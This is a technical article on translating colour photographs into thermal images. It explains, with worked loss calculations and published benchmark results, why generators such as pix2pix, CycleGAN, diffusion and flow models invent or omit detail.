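Even a translator that got both bonnets right would not give their temperatures if its training images stored only display brightness, as those in most paired datasets do. This is partly because radiometric cameras are expensive, and partly because researchers often discard the measurements, since networks that detect or match objects need contrast more than degrees. *AnyThermal* (2026), for instance, describes turning 16-bit thermal data into 8-bit images by stretching the values between a minimum and a maximum, enhancing the contrast and smoothing the result. The contrast step adjusts small regions separately, so two surfaces at the same temperature can become different greys in the same image.

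A network trained on such images inherits the ambiguity. The L1 loss penalises an error of 20 grey levels equally in every frame, but on a linear scale that error is 2 °C in a frame spanning 25 °C and 20 °C in one spanning 250 °C. The generated image has no temperature scale, so a viewer cannot tell from it which applies.

For the FLAME 3 dataset, Hopkins and colleagues flew drones over six prescribed fires, which land managers light on purpose, and collected 13,997 colour and thermal images. Each thermal image comes as a TIFF file with a temperature in degrees Celsius for every pixel and as a JPEG in a colour palette for viewing. None of the 15 earlier fire datasets they list contains such radiometric data. When a translator is trained to predict temperatures, its error can be measured in degrees, and researchers have since used such data to predict wildfire temperatures from colour images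 alone. The temperatures also help with labelling, because images whose hottest pixel is below about 80 °C rarely contain fire and those above about 200 °C usually do, though Hopkins and colleagues warn that these thresholds depend on the camera and the conditions.

The temperatures also contain errors. The cameras' upper limits were between 450 and 550 °C, but the burns reached about 650 °C, and anything above the limit is cut off. The conversion to degrees assumes an emissivity, so the temperatures recorded for the aluminium pans are probably wrong. Because the colour and thermal cameras sat side by side, some of their pixels were still misaligned by up to about 20 pixels after correction. For one of the drones at its maximum height of 122 metres, this is about 3.5 metres on the ground, enough to match a flame in one image with unburnt grass in the other.

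Hopkins and colleagues also trained small networks to decide whether an image contained fire and tested them on 430 images, half with fire and half without, from two burns the networks had not seen. The network trained on FLAME 3's colour photographs was right 56.5 per cent of the time, little better than chance, mostly because it labelled nearly every image as fire. Networks trained on thermal JPEGs and on temperature files were right 97.9 and 98.4 per cent of the time. The much lower score for photographs suggests that the thermal camera added a lot, although a bigger network might have got more out of the photographs. The two thermal scores differ by only two images, so the display brightness in the JPEGs was good enough for detecting fire, though measuring how hot a fire is would still require the temperature files.

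### Adding weather and time of day

Some of the missing facts are easy to obtain without a thermal camera. A drone records when and where it took each photograph, and a weather service can supply the air temperature and cloud cover. Sherpa, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *A Conditional U-Net Pipeline with Pre- and Post-Processing*, gave this information to a translator. For each of 612 pairs of aerial images from cities in the American Midwest, they compiled 15 numbers describing the location, time of day, and weather conditions such as solar radiation and wind.

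Their U-Net shrinks the photograph to a grid of 24 × 24 points with 512 maps. A small network turns the 15 numbers into a multiplier $\gamma$ and an offset $\beta$ for each map $h$:

$$\hat{h}=\gamma h+\beta$$

If one of the maps responds to vegetation, for example, the network can strengthen or weaken it depending on the time of day. Sherpa and colleagues report that solar radiation and time of day helped the model predict whether plants would be warmer or cooler than buildings. But each multiplier applies to the whole map, and both parked cars are in the same weather, so the 15 numbers cannot show which engine is warm.

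They compared this U-Net with a pix2pix variant and with ThermalGen, a flow model that they used as released, without further training on their images. The score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the range of possible pixel values with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{range}}{\text{RMSE}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{range}}=10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$$

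For the best model's 14.55 dB, this gives 10⁻⁰·⁷²⁷⁵, or about 0.19. The conversions below are approximate because the published scores are averages over many images.

| Model | PSNR | RMSE as a share of the display range | RMSE in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with weather data | 14.55 dB | 19% | 48 |
| Pix2pix variant | 13.42 dB | 21% | 54 |
| ThermalGen, not retrained | 7.56 dB | 42% | 107 |

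An error of 19 per cent is large. It could mean that every pixel is 48 levels too bright or too dark, or that 3.5 per cent of the pixels are white instead of black and the rest are correct. A blank mid-grey rectangle would score 10.8 dB against a thermal image that used all grey levels equally. ThermalGen scored lower, at 7.56 dB, which Sherpa and colleagues rightly attribute to domain shift, since it was trained on images from other places and cameras. None of these errors can be converted into degrees.

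The pix2pix variant scored 1.13 dB lower than the U-Net, most likely because it was trained with a different loss. The U-Net's loss directly rewarded similarity in structure and edges, while the variant used pix2pix's standard combination of adversarial and L1 loss. Sherpa and colleagues partly read the table as evidence that weather data help, and suggest that the variant did worse because adversarial training cannot match the gains from weather data. But by their own description, the variant's generator is the same U-Net with the same 15 numbers, so weather data cannot explain the gap.

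Training the same U-Net with and without the weather data would isolate its effect. Sherpa and colleagues report that weather and location data contributed the most in their ablations. This is physically plausible, but they give no scores for the comparison, so readers can't tell how large the benefit was. The only figure they give is for the image processing before and after the network, which added roughly 1 dB.

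### Hours that the model had never seen

Fang, Hui and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Solar-Conditioned Flow Matching for Multitemporal Aerial Visible-to-Infrared Image Translation* (November 2026). They started from ThermalGen and trained several versions on the same images, changing only the information about time that each version received. The images were 5,274 aerial visible-infrared pairs from a single site, recorded in 14 different hours of the day and night.

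The Solar-Flow model receives the height of the sun, the drone's altitude and a "thermal phase clock", which amounts to the hours since the last sunrise. The clock is necessary because the sun reaches the same height in the morning and again in the afternoon, when the ground has had hours to warm up. Software can calculate the sun's height and the clock for any time and place. One rival version received only the local hour, as one of 24 categories, and another received none of this information.

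At the hours covered by the training data, the solar information made almost no difference:

| Period | PSNR, no time information | PSNR, local hour | PSNR, solar information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 20.92 | 20.53 | 20.95 |
| Daytime | 18.33 | 18.03 | 18.41 |
| Evening | 19.03 | 18.85 | 19.01 |
| Night | 19.95 | 19.72 | 19.89 |

The photograph may contain some information about the time of day, which would make this less surprising. Shadows and the colour of the light give clues by day. For the night pairs, Fang and colleagues reprojected an aerial photomosaic to match each thermal frame instead of using night photographs, and a network might learn to recognise such inputs as night scenes. With only one site, it could also learn what particular roofs and roads usually look like.

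The versions differed much more at hours absent from the training data. For those hours, Fang and colleagues measured how far the average brightness of the generated images was from the expected value. The error was 34.7 with no time information, 25.1 with the local hour and 15.7 with the solar information. Pix2pix's error also fell, from 34.1 to 21.6, when it received the same information, but its PSNR dropped from 19.03 to 17.06 dB and its images became blurrier. Solar information therefore seems to help more than one kind of generator adjust overall brightness to the hour.

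However, Fang and colleagues had no real images from those hours. They interpolated the expected brightness from the hours they did have, and judged an image generated for 04:30 by its resemblance to a real one from 03:44. Average brightness also doesn't show whether individual objects are right, since an image could match the expected average with every car wrong.

The brightness of the generated images is not a measure of temperature. The examples that Fang and colleagues describe are brightest in the early morning and darkest around noon, although the ground is normally warmer at noon. Scaling each frame's brightness separately could explain this, because a few very hot roofs would darken everything else in the frame. If so, the model has learned how the camera's display changes over the day. Fang and colleagues list temperature calibration and weather records as future work.

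### Facts about individual objects

To tell the two cars apart, a translator needs information about each one. *TherA* (Lee, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) lets the user specify an object's state, the weather and the time of day. *Text2Thermal* uses captions that describe each object's material and whether it is giving off heat. It can generate a thermal image from a caption alone or from a caption and a photograph.

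Qazi and colleagues tested which parts of the caption mattered by removing them one at a time from the text-only version. They measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones, and where a lower score is better.

| Caption | FID |
|---|---|
| Complete | 109.27 |
| Without weather | 124.54 |
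| Without material | 126.17 |
| Without colour | 121.98 |
| Without heat state | 121.85 |

Every removal worsened the FID score, but removing the colour of objects worsened it as much as removing their heat state. A car's colour affects its thermal image far less than a running engine does, so FID is probably a poor test of whether the right car is warm. A set of images with a realistic share of warm bonnets can score well even if the warm bonnets are on the wrong cars.

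Qazi and colleagues had a language model write the captions, and they gave it the true thermal image of each scene as well as the photograph. They did this for the test images too, so the captions could include heat information that nobody could have obtained from the photograph. Even with the photograph and such a caption, the image-generating model reached only 14.22 dB on a set of driving images, which again corresponds to an error of about 19 per cent of the display range. In one failure that Qazi and colleagues show, the generated image left out a pedestrian mentioned in the caption.

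## Why does the network invent detail instead of leaving it blurred?

A colour photograph may not show whether a parked car's engine is hot, but the generator still has to give the bonnet some brightness in the thermal image. Mid-grey would at least look uncertain, but conditional GANs tend to draw a bonnet that looks clearly hot or clearly cold. A calculation with one idealised car shows why.

Suppose thermal brightness runs from 0 to 1, with a hot bonnet at 0.9 and a cold one at 0.2. Among the training cars that look just like this one, 40 per cent have hot bonnets and 60 per cent have cold ones, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two groups.

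### What each loss rewards

Suppose first that the only loss is the squared error, the square of the difference between the true and the generated brightness. A generator that draws every such car at brightness $c$ has an average squared error of

$$0.4\,(0.9-c)^2+0.6\,(0.2-c)^2=0.1176+(c-0.48)^2$$

The best choice is the mean, 0.48, although no car in the training data has that brightness. Isola and colleagues blame this averaging of plausible answers for the blur in images from networks trained on squared error. The grey bonnet does convey the 40 per cent probability that the engine is hot, since 0.48 is 40 per cent of the way from cold to hot, but a viewer would probably think the car was lukewarm.

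Pix2pix uses the L1 loss because it blurs less. For any brightness between the two true values, the average absolute error is

$$0.4\,(0.9-c)+0.6\,(c-0.2)=0.24+0.2\,c$$

The L1 loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.2, the median value for the training cars. A network trained on that loss alone would therefore draw every such car as cold, without blur.

Real engines cool gradually, so bonnets take many values between 0.2 and 0.9, and the median usually falls somewhere in the middle. Fine texture disappears for a similar reason. If each pixel of a rough road is as likely to be slightly lighter than average as slightly darker, the medians form a flat grey.

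The L1 loss can also erase objects. Suppose a hot exhaust has left a warm spot on the road in one of three places, all equally likely. Each place is cold in two cases out of three, so the median, which minimizes the L1 loss, is cold everywhere and the spot vanishes. The resulting clean road is invented detail, even without an adversarial loss.

The adversarial loss rewards the generator for images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. For each pair it sees, the best possible discriminator returns the proportion of similar-looking pairs that are real. If the generator always draws a grey bonnet, every pair with a grey bonnet is generated, so the discriminator makes no mistakes and the adversarial loss is 0, the worst result for the generator. If the generator always draws a cold bonnet, then among 100 real and 100 generated pairs, 160 have cold bonnets and 60 of those are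 real. The discriminator therefore gives them 0.375, and the loss falls to −1.06. A generator that randomly drew 40 per cent of the bonnets hot and the rest cold would reduce the discriminator to guessing and lower the loss to −1.39.

| What the generator draws | Average absolute error (L1) | Average squared error | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always grey (0.48) | 0.336 | 0.118 | 0 |
| Always cold (0.2) | 0.280 | 0.196 | −1.06 |
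| Always hot (0.9) | 0.420 | 0.294 | −0.84 |
| Hot 40% of the time, at random | 0.336 | 0.235 | −1.39 |

Lower is better in every column. The grey bonnet scores best only on squared error, which pix2pix does not use. A generator that draws grey bonnets can reduce both of pix2pix's losses by drawing cold ones instead.

### Right proportions, wrong cars

The generator in the last row is ideal in one sense, because a thousand of its images would contain about the right number of hot cars. But whether it draws a car as hot or cold does not depend on that car's engine. Out of 100 such cars, it draws on average 24 hot ones as cold and 24 cold ones as hot, so it is wrong 48 per cent of the time.

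The random generator's squared error is also twice that of the grey bonnet. Lee and colleagues (2019), who studied why pix2pix's outputs hardly vary, divide such errors into three parts: the spread of the true values, which no generator can avoid, the generator's bias, and the spread of its own outputs. Here the spread of the true values contributes 0.118. The random generator has no bias, but its own spread adds another 0.118. Doubling the error lowers PSNR by 3 dB, so a benchmark based on PSNR would rank the blurry generator above one that reproduces the true proportions.

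Unlike the random generator, pix2pix gives nearly the same output each time for the same photograph. It has to settle on hot or cold, and both of its losses are lower for cold, so it draws all 100 cars cold, including the 40 hot ones. It makes fewer errors than the random generator, but anyone using its images to look for hot engines would never find one.

Random numbers would not help much while the L1 loss has a large weight. For this one car, it is possible to calculate how often the best generator would draw a hot bonnet at different weights, again assuming a perfect discriminator:

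| Weight of the L1 loss | Share of cars drawn hot |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 100, as in pix2pix | about 0.00002% |

*Conditional Generative Modeling via Learning the Latent Space* (2020) proves that adding such a loss at any weight moves the best generator away from the one the adversarial loss alone would produce. The figures in the table exaggerate the effect because they treat the car as the whole image. In a full street scene, a small bonnet contributes little to the average L1 loss but appears in many overlapping patches, so the adversarial loss has more influence than in the table.

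### Why the discriminator cannot correct the error

The discriminator receives the generated thermal image and the true one in separate pairs, so it never compares them. From many such pairs, it can learn that cars like this one have cold bonnets slightly more often than hot ones, but not which kind this car has.

Suppose the random generator draws the bonnet hot. The best discriminator gives the pair a score of 0.5 whether the real engine was hot or cold, so it passes the same correction back to the generator in both cases.

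A large enough discriminator could memorise which training cars were hot and reject images that got them wrong, but this would not help the network predict whether a car in a new photograph was hot.

Sometimes the photograph does contain a clue, such as a driver walking away from the car with keys in hand. The generator could learn the connection through the L1 loss, but a PatchGAN would not penalise it for ignoring the clue if no patch contains both the driver and the bonnet. Granstedt and colleagues list distribution-matching losses and networks with too narrow a field of view among the causes of hallucination in medical images.

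### Pix2pix's own results

In the pix2pix paper's comparison of patch sizes, Isola and colleagues note that the 70 × 70 discriminator forces outputs that are "sharp, even if incorrect", in both shape and colour. With the L1 loss alone, uncertain regions came out blurry and desaturated.

In one example from Isola and colleagues, the generator received a label map that marked an area as a bus but gave no colour. It made the bus grey when trained with the L1 loss alone, and red when trained with a discriminator that judged single pixels. Isola and colleagues also compared the colours of all the generated street scenes with those of real photographs. The L1 loss produced too narrow a range of colours, and the adversarial loss brought the range closer to the real one. As with the hot and cold cars, the collection as a whole became more realistic, but nothing in the label map indicated that this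 bus was red.

Isola and colleagues also ran the task in reverse and generated label maps from photographs, where every pixel has a correct label:

| Training loss | Per-pixel accuracy | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Conditional GAN only | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| L1 and conditional GAN | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The conditional GAN mislabelled 26 per cent of the pixels, while the network trained with the L1 loss mislabelled only 14 per cent. The conditional GAN did better in the test on generated photographs, but there any recognisable car in the right place scored well, whereas here each label has to match the photograph.

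The label maps generated from street photographs contain small false objects, which Isola and colleagues called hallucinated. The photograph largely determines the correct labels, so ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain these objects. Real label maps of streets are full of small shapes such as poles and signs, so the discriminator would be more likely to classify a generated map as real if it had a few extra ones in believable places than if it had none.

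The gap of 0.03 between the L1 loss and the combination is too small to mean much, since the standard version of pix2pix had scores 0.11 apart in two of the paper's other comparisons. The gap between the L1 loss and the conditional GAN is only slightly larger than that, at 0.12, but the per-class scores show the same order and the false objects are visible in the images. Isola and colleagues concluded that a loss such as L1 is mostly sufficient for tasks like this one, where the goal is less ambiguous.

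### How the training mix decides what appears

If the generator fills gaps with whatever is typical, the training set should determine what it invents. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* by changing the share of brain scans with tumours.

They translated between two types of MRI scan, FLAIR and T1, which show the same tissue with different contrast. Their data were simulated scans available in both types, so they could compare each translation with the true image. Of 1,700 slices, half with tumours, they used 1,400 to build training sets and kept 300 for testing. They trained three kinds of network on each of 11 mixes, from no slices with tumours to only slices with tumours, making 33 networks in all.

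CycleGAN trained on unpaired scans. Half of its FLAIR scans always showed tumours, and only the share of T1 scans with tumours changed. The other two networks, a conditional GAN and one trained with the L1 loss alone, used paired scans, so the share with tumours changed in both scan types together.

A small classifier, used in place of a doctor, labelled each translated test scan as healthy or as showing a tumour. The test scans were the same every time, so a faithful translator would have produced the same share of scans with tumours whatever mix of scans it was trained on.

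| Network | Training data | What happened as the share of tumours rose |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Unpaired | The classifier found tumours in more and more of the translated scans |
| Conditional GAN | Paired | The classifier's results were steadier, but the pixel error changed with the mix |
| L1 only | Paired | Little changed, except that the network failed on tumours when it had trained on none |

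In the most extreme cases, a CycleGAN trained on healthy T1 scans removed tumours from images of sick patients, and one whose T1 training scans all contained tumours added them to images of healthy brains. The L1 network could still translate healthy brains when every training slice contained a tumour, probably because each slice also contained plenty of healthy tissue.

The classifier was right only 80 per cent of the time on the test set, so its label for any single scan is weak evidence. Cohen and colleagues also call their opening example a caricature. But a trend across 11 CycleGANs is hard to explain by classifier error. The classifier may also have missed part of the effect. Cohen and colleagues show scans that it labelled correctly for all 33 networks, in which the tumour still faded when tumours were rare in training and grew when they were common. They advised doctors not to interpret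 such translations directly without tools to verify them, but did not object to their use as training data.

CycleGAN did worst because unpaired training can directly reward changing a scan's content. Its discriminator compares the translated scans as a group with the real T1 scans. If 50 per cent of the input scans show tumours but 80 per cent of the real T1 scans do, the generator can reach 80 per cent only by adding tumours to at least 30 of every 100 scans.

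The same thing happens in street scenes. In *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2020) translated images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto* into the style of Cityscapes photographs. The game images contained more sky and the photographs more trees, and existing methods turned some of the sky into vegetation. Jia and colleagues explain that cycle consistency did not prevent this because CycleGAN can hide information about the original sky in the translated image.

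*Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) reports the same problem in translating daytime driving photographs into night-time ones, both with GANs and with newer generators that work in several steps. Night photographs are full of headlights and traffic signals, so a discriminator can come to treat these lights as part of the night-time style. The generator is then rewarded for adding red and green signals or tail lights where there are none.

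Li and colleagues added a second output to the discriminator, which marks pixels that look like a car, a traffic light or another labelled object. The generator's loss rises if such pixels appear outside the areas where people labelled objects in the daytime photograph. They report that, with this change, a detection program trained on the translated images scored 15.5 per cent higher overall and 31.7 per cent higher for traffic lights. The method needs labels during training, and it only suppresses invented objects of the labelled kinds.

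In the closest recent counterpart to the tumour experiment, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026, *UOTIP*) trained networks to sharpen blurred pictures of cats and dogs without matched pairs of blurred and sharp images. The blurred set was always half cats and half dogs, while the sharp set ranged from equal numbers to four cats for every dog. Their method relaxes the requirement that the outputs match the sharp set exactly, so a group that makes up 20 per cent of one set can correspond to a group that makes up 30 per cent of the other. It scored as well as or better than the stricter methods at every ratio. This is consistent with strict matching causing the problem, but the scores measured image quality, and the experiment did not count how many dogs had turned into cats.

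### How much paired data and the L1 loss help

One objection is that most of these failures come from unpaired training, whereas pix2pix has both pairs and an L1 loss that penalizes differences from the target image. There is good evidence for this. *Virtual Histology with Photon Absorption Remote Sensing* (2023) describes training the same CycleGAN with and without pairs to show how unstained tissue would look with the usual pink and purple stain. The network invented tissue structures when trained without pairs, but avoided this with even loosely aligned pairs in all four examples shown. This was a visual comparison, not a count over many samples.

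Pairs do not remove the bias entirely. In the tumour experiment, Cohen and colleagues point out that a discriminator may still devote more or less of its capacity to tumours depending on how common they are. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022), a review of cancer imaging, gives the example of translating film mammograms into digital ones. If most of the digital images show cancer, the discriminator may learn to treat signs of cancer as evidence that an image is real, which rewards the generator for adding them. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) similarly warns that a model trained on many scans with liver lesions may add lesions to healthy livers.

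Osuala and colleagues describe the paired network in the tumour experiment as pix2pix and note that it was more stable than CycleGAN, though it probably still hallucinated. But according to Cohen and colleagues' formulas, their conditional GAN was trained without an L1 loss. The experiment therefore tested paired training with an adversarial loss and with an L1 loss, but never with both together, as in pix2pix. The best measure of the combination is still the label-map test, where adding the L1 loss raised the conditional GAN's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.83, closing three quarters of the gap to L1 alone.

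More recent comparisons have not filled this gap. *GAN-Based Cross-Modality Brain MRI Synthesis*, which compares paired and unpaired training, warns that cycle consistency cannot guarantee fine details of disease. It used whole-image scores for evaluation, and says that testing on individual lesions, such as by outlining them, would be more thorough.

Osuala and colleagues suggest an extra loss for the areas that matter most. If doctors have outlined the tumours in the training scans, this loss can penalise errors inside the outlines more heavily. That should help the network reproduce small features, which otherwise hardly affect the average error over the whole image.

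These remedies all work best when the input shows what the output should contain. A tumour is usually visible in the FLAIR scan, so a network trained on pairs can learn to reproduce it in the translated scan. This is probably why the training mix affected the L1 network so little. But the heat of an engine is often not visible in a colour photograph. Penalising errors on bonnets more heavily would multiply the loss for predicting hot and for predicting cold by the same factor, so predicting cold would still give the lower loss.

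For such a car, the output still depends on the mix of hot and cold cars in the training data, even with perfect pairs. If 60 per cent of the training cars were hot instead of 40 per cent, the median would jump from 0.2 to 0.9, and the generator would draw every car hot. Two teams that collected their pairs at a taxi rank and a long-stay car park could therefore get opposite thermal images from the same photograph. More pairs from the same places would improve each network's estimate of the proportion of hot cars there, but would provide no information about this car's engine.

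## Would a better generator stop inventing detail?

A better generator can stop omitting a pedestrian who is plainly visible in the photograph, but it cannot determine whether a parked car's engine is warm if the photograph contains no clue. Since pix2pix appeared, researchers have built much stronger generators, mainly diffusion and flow models. Others have proved limits that apply to any generator, which help to interpret the newer models' scores.

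### Accuracy against realism

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) studies programs that estimate an image from an input that does not fully determine it. It compares distortion, the average error $\Delta$ between each output $\hat{y}$ and its true image $y$, with the realism gap $d$, the difference between the outputs as a group and the true images as a group. When the gap is zero, even a perfect judge shown an image without its input can only guess whether it is real.

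For any permitted average error $D$, the smallest possible realism gap is

$$P(D)=\min\, d(p_{\text{true}},p_{\text{gen}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[\Delta(y,\hat{y})]\le D$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the distributions of true and generated images, and the minimum covers every possible generator. Blau and Michaeli prove that this gap can only shrink or stay the same as the permitted error grows, whichever measure of error is used. For most common measures of the gap, the curve is also convex, so the last improvements in accuracy cost the most realism, and the last improvements in realism cost the most accuracy.

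Only a generator already on the curve has to give up one for the other. A poor generator lies well above it and can improve both.

For squared error, the price of perfect realism has a ceiling. If $D_{\min}$ is the lowest error that any generator can reach and $D_{\max}$ the lowest error compatible with a realism gap of zero, then

$$D_{\max}\le 2D_{\min}$$

A generator loses exactly this much, 3 dB in PSNR, if it picks its output at random from the images that fit the input, each with its true probability given that input, as the random generator did in the car calculation.

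Perfect realism sometimes adds less error than random drawing does. Suppose a quantity and the noise added to it in the input both follow bell curves with a variance of 1. The most accurate estimate has a squared error of 0.5, but such estimates cluster too closely around the average. Stretching them to the right spread gives perfect realism at an error of 0.59, while random drawing gives 1.0. The stretched estimates count as perfectly realistic because Blau and Michaeli judge the outputs only as a group. For any single input, the program still returns one answer, although many true values are possible.

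Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, and none combined very low error with very high realism. The most realistic programs had nearly 1.4 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or close to twice the squared error. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) covers later work that extends the tradeoff to compression, where the number of bits is a third constraint.

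### Realism for each input

*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Regev Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard. (Regev Cohen is not the Cohen of the tumour experiment.) For perfect realism, the outputs for each input must have the same distribution as the true images that could match it. The stretched estimates would fail, because they give one answer for each input even when many true values are possible.

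Their measure of uncertainty comes from information theory. The inherent uncertainty of a problem is

$$U_{\text{inherent}}=\frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{\frac{2}{n}h(y\mid x)}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $h(y\mid x)$ is the entropy of the true image $y$ once the input $x$ is known. For a single pixel whose possible values follow a bell curve, this formula gives their variance.

Regev Cohen and colleagues apply the same measure to the error, $\hat{y}-y$. They prove that the error's uncertainty is at least $U_{\text{inherent}}$ for every generator and at least $2U_{\text{inherent}}$ for one with perfect realism. The bound doubles for the same reason as in the car calculation, where the spread of the outputs added to the spread of the true values.

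The proof derives the curve between the two extremes for a particular measure of realism, and Regev Cohen and colleagues only conjecture that other measures behave similarly. It also uses a form of entropy suited to quantities that vary continuously. If a bonnet could take only two exact brightnesses, this formula would give it zero inherent uncertainty, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Real bonnets cool gradually, so the result is more useful for them.

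### How large a false detail can be

Both of these results concern averages. Iagaru and colleagues, whose work appeared in May 2026, ask instead how wrong an output could be for a single input. They assume that a process $f$ turns the true image into the measurement, with some added noise $e$ of limited size:

$$x=f(y)+e,\qquad \lVert e\rVert<\epsilon$$

In photo enlargement, for example, $f$ is the shrinking that produced the small version. The feasible set $F_x$ contains every realistic image that could have produced the measurement $x$. Its diameter is the largest difference between any two images in the set.

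Suppose the two most different images in the set are 10 units apart. An output 3 units from one must be at least 7 from the other, and an output exactly halfway is 5 units from both. So any generator's output will be wrong by at least half the diameter for at least one possible scene.

Iagaru and colleagues turn this into two statements about false detail for generators whose outputs are realistic and consistent, meaning that applying $f$ to the output gives back the measurement to within the noise. For such a generator, no false detail can be larger than the diameter. But if its outputs for one measurement all lie close together, there is a possible scene for which it adds or removes a false detail of any size up to half the diameter. A generator that gives only one output per measurement always meets this condition. The same holds for a generator with realistic outputs that hardly change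 when noise is added to the measurement.

Iagaru and colleagues call these unavoidable details small, but only in comparison with the feasible set. If one possible scene contains a house and another an empty field, half the set's diameter is a large error. The theorem also gives no probability, so the scene that exposes the error could be rare.

Iagaru and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels and trained a network three times to enlarge them again, with no noise, moderate noise and stronger noise. Without noise, they found no false details in the first 100 test images. Moderate noise produced some, and stronger noise produced more and worse ones, such as a 4 that came out as a 9. The network design was the same each time, so the extra errors came from the poorer measurements. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that preventing such errors requires changing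 the problem so that fewer scenes fit each measurement.

### Which limits apply to colour and thermal images

The tradeoff between accuracy and realism applies to colour-to-thermal translation. Blau and Michaeli's proof requires only that inputs and true images are drawn in pairs from some population, and that the input does not fully determine the true image. Regev Cohen and colleagues describe their input as a degraded copy of the true image, and a colour photograph is not a degraded copy of a thermal image. But the doubling depends only on the spread of true images for a given input, so it should hold here too.

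The theorems of Iagaru and colleagues are harder to apply, because no process $f$ turns a thermal image into a photograph. A thermal image does not record paint colour, for instance. A user therefore cannot apply $f$ to a generated thermal image and check that the result matches the original photograph. Without that check, the upper limit on false detail gives no protection.

The halfway argument still holds, since it requires only two thermal images that fit the same photograph, as with the two parked cars. If their bonnets are again at 0.9 and 0.2, any single answer is wrong by at least 0.35 for one of the cars.

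Iagaru and colleagues also offer a substitute for an unknown $f$. With enough paired data, one can look for nearly identical inputs and measure how much their true images differ. For colour and thermal images, finding photographs that match almost exactly is more realistic for small patches than for whole streets. The result can only underestimate the true diameter, because a dataset never contains every possible scene.

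### How diffusion and flow models use the photograph

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *ThermalDiffusion* (Bansal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for driving scenes. During training, the program adds random noise to a real thermal image and gives the network the noisy image together with the colour photograph. The network predicts the noise so that the program can subtract it. To translate a new photograph, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, giving the network the photograph every time.

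Flow models do much the same with a different prediction. In the simplest version, the program mixes the true image $z_0$ with noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\varepsilon$$

The network learns the velocity $\varepsilon-z_0$, which is the rate at which $z_t$ changes with $t$. If a pixel's true value is 0.9 and the noise is −0.3, the halfway mixture is 0.3 and the velocity is −1.2. Going back half a unit of time gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, the true value. In use, the network has to estimate the velocity from the mixture and the photograph, so the program takes many small steps.

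Both kinds of model usually train with squared error, which made earlier networks blur, but they avoid most of the blur by producing the image in steps. At the start, the network's best prediction is an average over everything that fits the photograph. The random starting noise tips the picture slightly towards a hot or cold bonnet, and each later step builds on that. An ideal model of this kind would draw hot and cold bonnets in their true proportions. It would be a practical version of the random generator from the proofs, with twice the minimum squared error.

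Many of these models also use guidance. At each step, the program makes one prediction with the photograph and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. This ties the output more closely to the photograph and usually makes it less varied. In *SC-Diff*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised the photograph's guidance scale from 0.5 to 1.5 on driving images and left everything else alone. PSNR rose from 16.00 to 18.89 dB, and FID fell from 128 to 57.

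Diffusion does not guarantee a better result. In an early comparison, *When Visible-to-Thermal Facial GAN Beats Conditional Diffusion* (Ordun, Raff and Purushotham, 2023) found that its own specialised GAN produced better thermal faces than a diffusion model. However, limited computing power restricted the diffusion model to images of 128 × 128 pixels, so the result does not settle how the two methods compare in general.

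Diffusion models are also sensitive to domain shift. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on daytime images, another on night images and a third on both. On night images, the daytime model had an FID of 241, compared with 162 for the night model. The third model had the lowest PSNR on night images, 13.86 dB, despite having the most training data. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the high contrast of the daytime images biased it.

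### ThermalGen and the models it replaced

Xiao and colleagues, who built the flow model ThermalGen, made the broadest comparison. They trained the model on about 200,000 colour-thermal pairs from satellites, drones, cars and hand-held cameras. The network receives a compressed version of the photograph joined to the noisy thermal image, and generates its output in 50 steps. It also receives a learned code for each dataset, which represents the camera, viewpoint and conditions.

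Xiao and colleagues trained most of the rival models on the same collection. The table shows three of their nine test datasets. M³FD contains street and countryside scenes, FLIR contains driving scenes, and Boson-night pairs satellite photographs with aerial thermal images taken at night. VQGAN is a later GAN that builds images from a learned set of codes. DDIM and BBDM are diffusion models. Higher PSNR and lower FID are better.

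| Model | M³FD PSNR | M³FD FID | FLIR PSNR | FLIR FID | Boson-night PSNR | Boson-night FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2pix | 21.10 | 128 | 17.13 | 224 | 23.71 | 150 |
| Pix2pixHD | 19.37 | 112 | 15.63 | 165 | 21.46 | 106 |
| CycleGAN | 11.28 | 171 | 11.15 | 138 | 17.27 | 120 |
| VQGAN | 21.02 | 79 | 16.95 | 141 | 24.55 | 207 |
| DDIM | 11.15 | 229 | 11.24 | 297 | 18.31 | 203 |
| BBDM | 17.26 | 121 | 16.10 | 178 | 17.85 | 141 |
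| ThermalGen | 23.73 | 36 | 17.10 | 70 | 21.88 | 161 |

ThermalGen had the best PSNR on six of the nine datasets and the best FID on five. On M³FD it beat pix2pix by 2.63 dB, making its squared error about 45 per cent lower. The lowest possible error is no higher than ThermalGen's, so at least 45 per cent of pix2pix's squared error on these images was avoidable.

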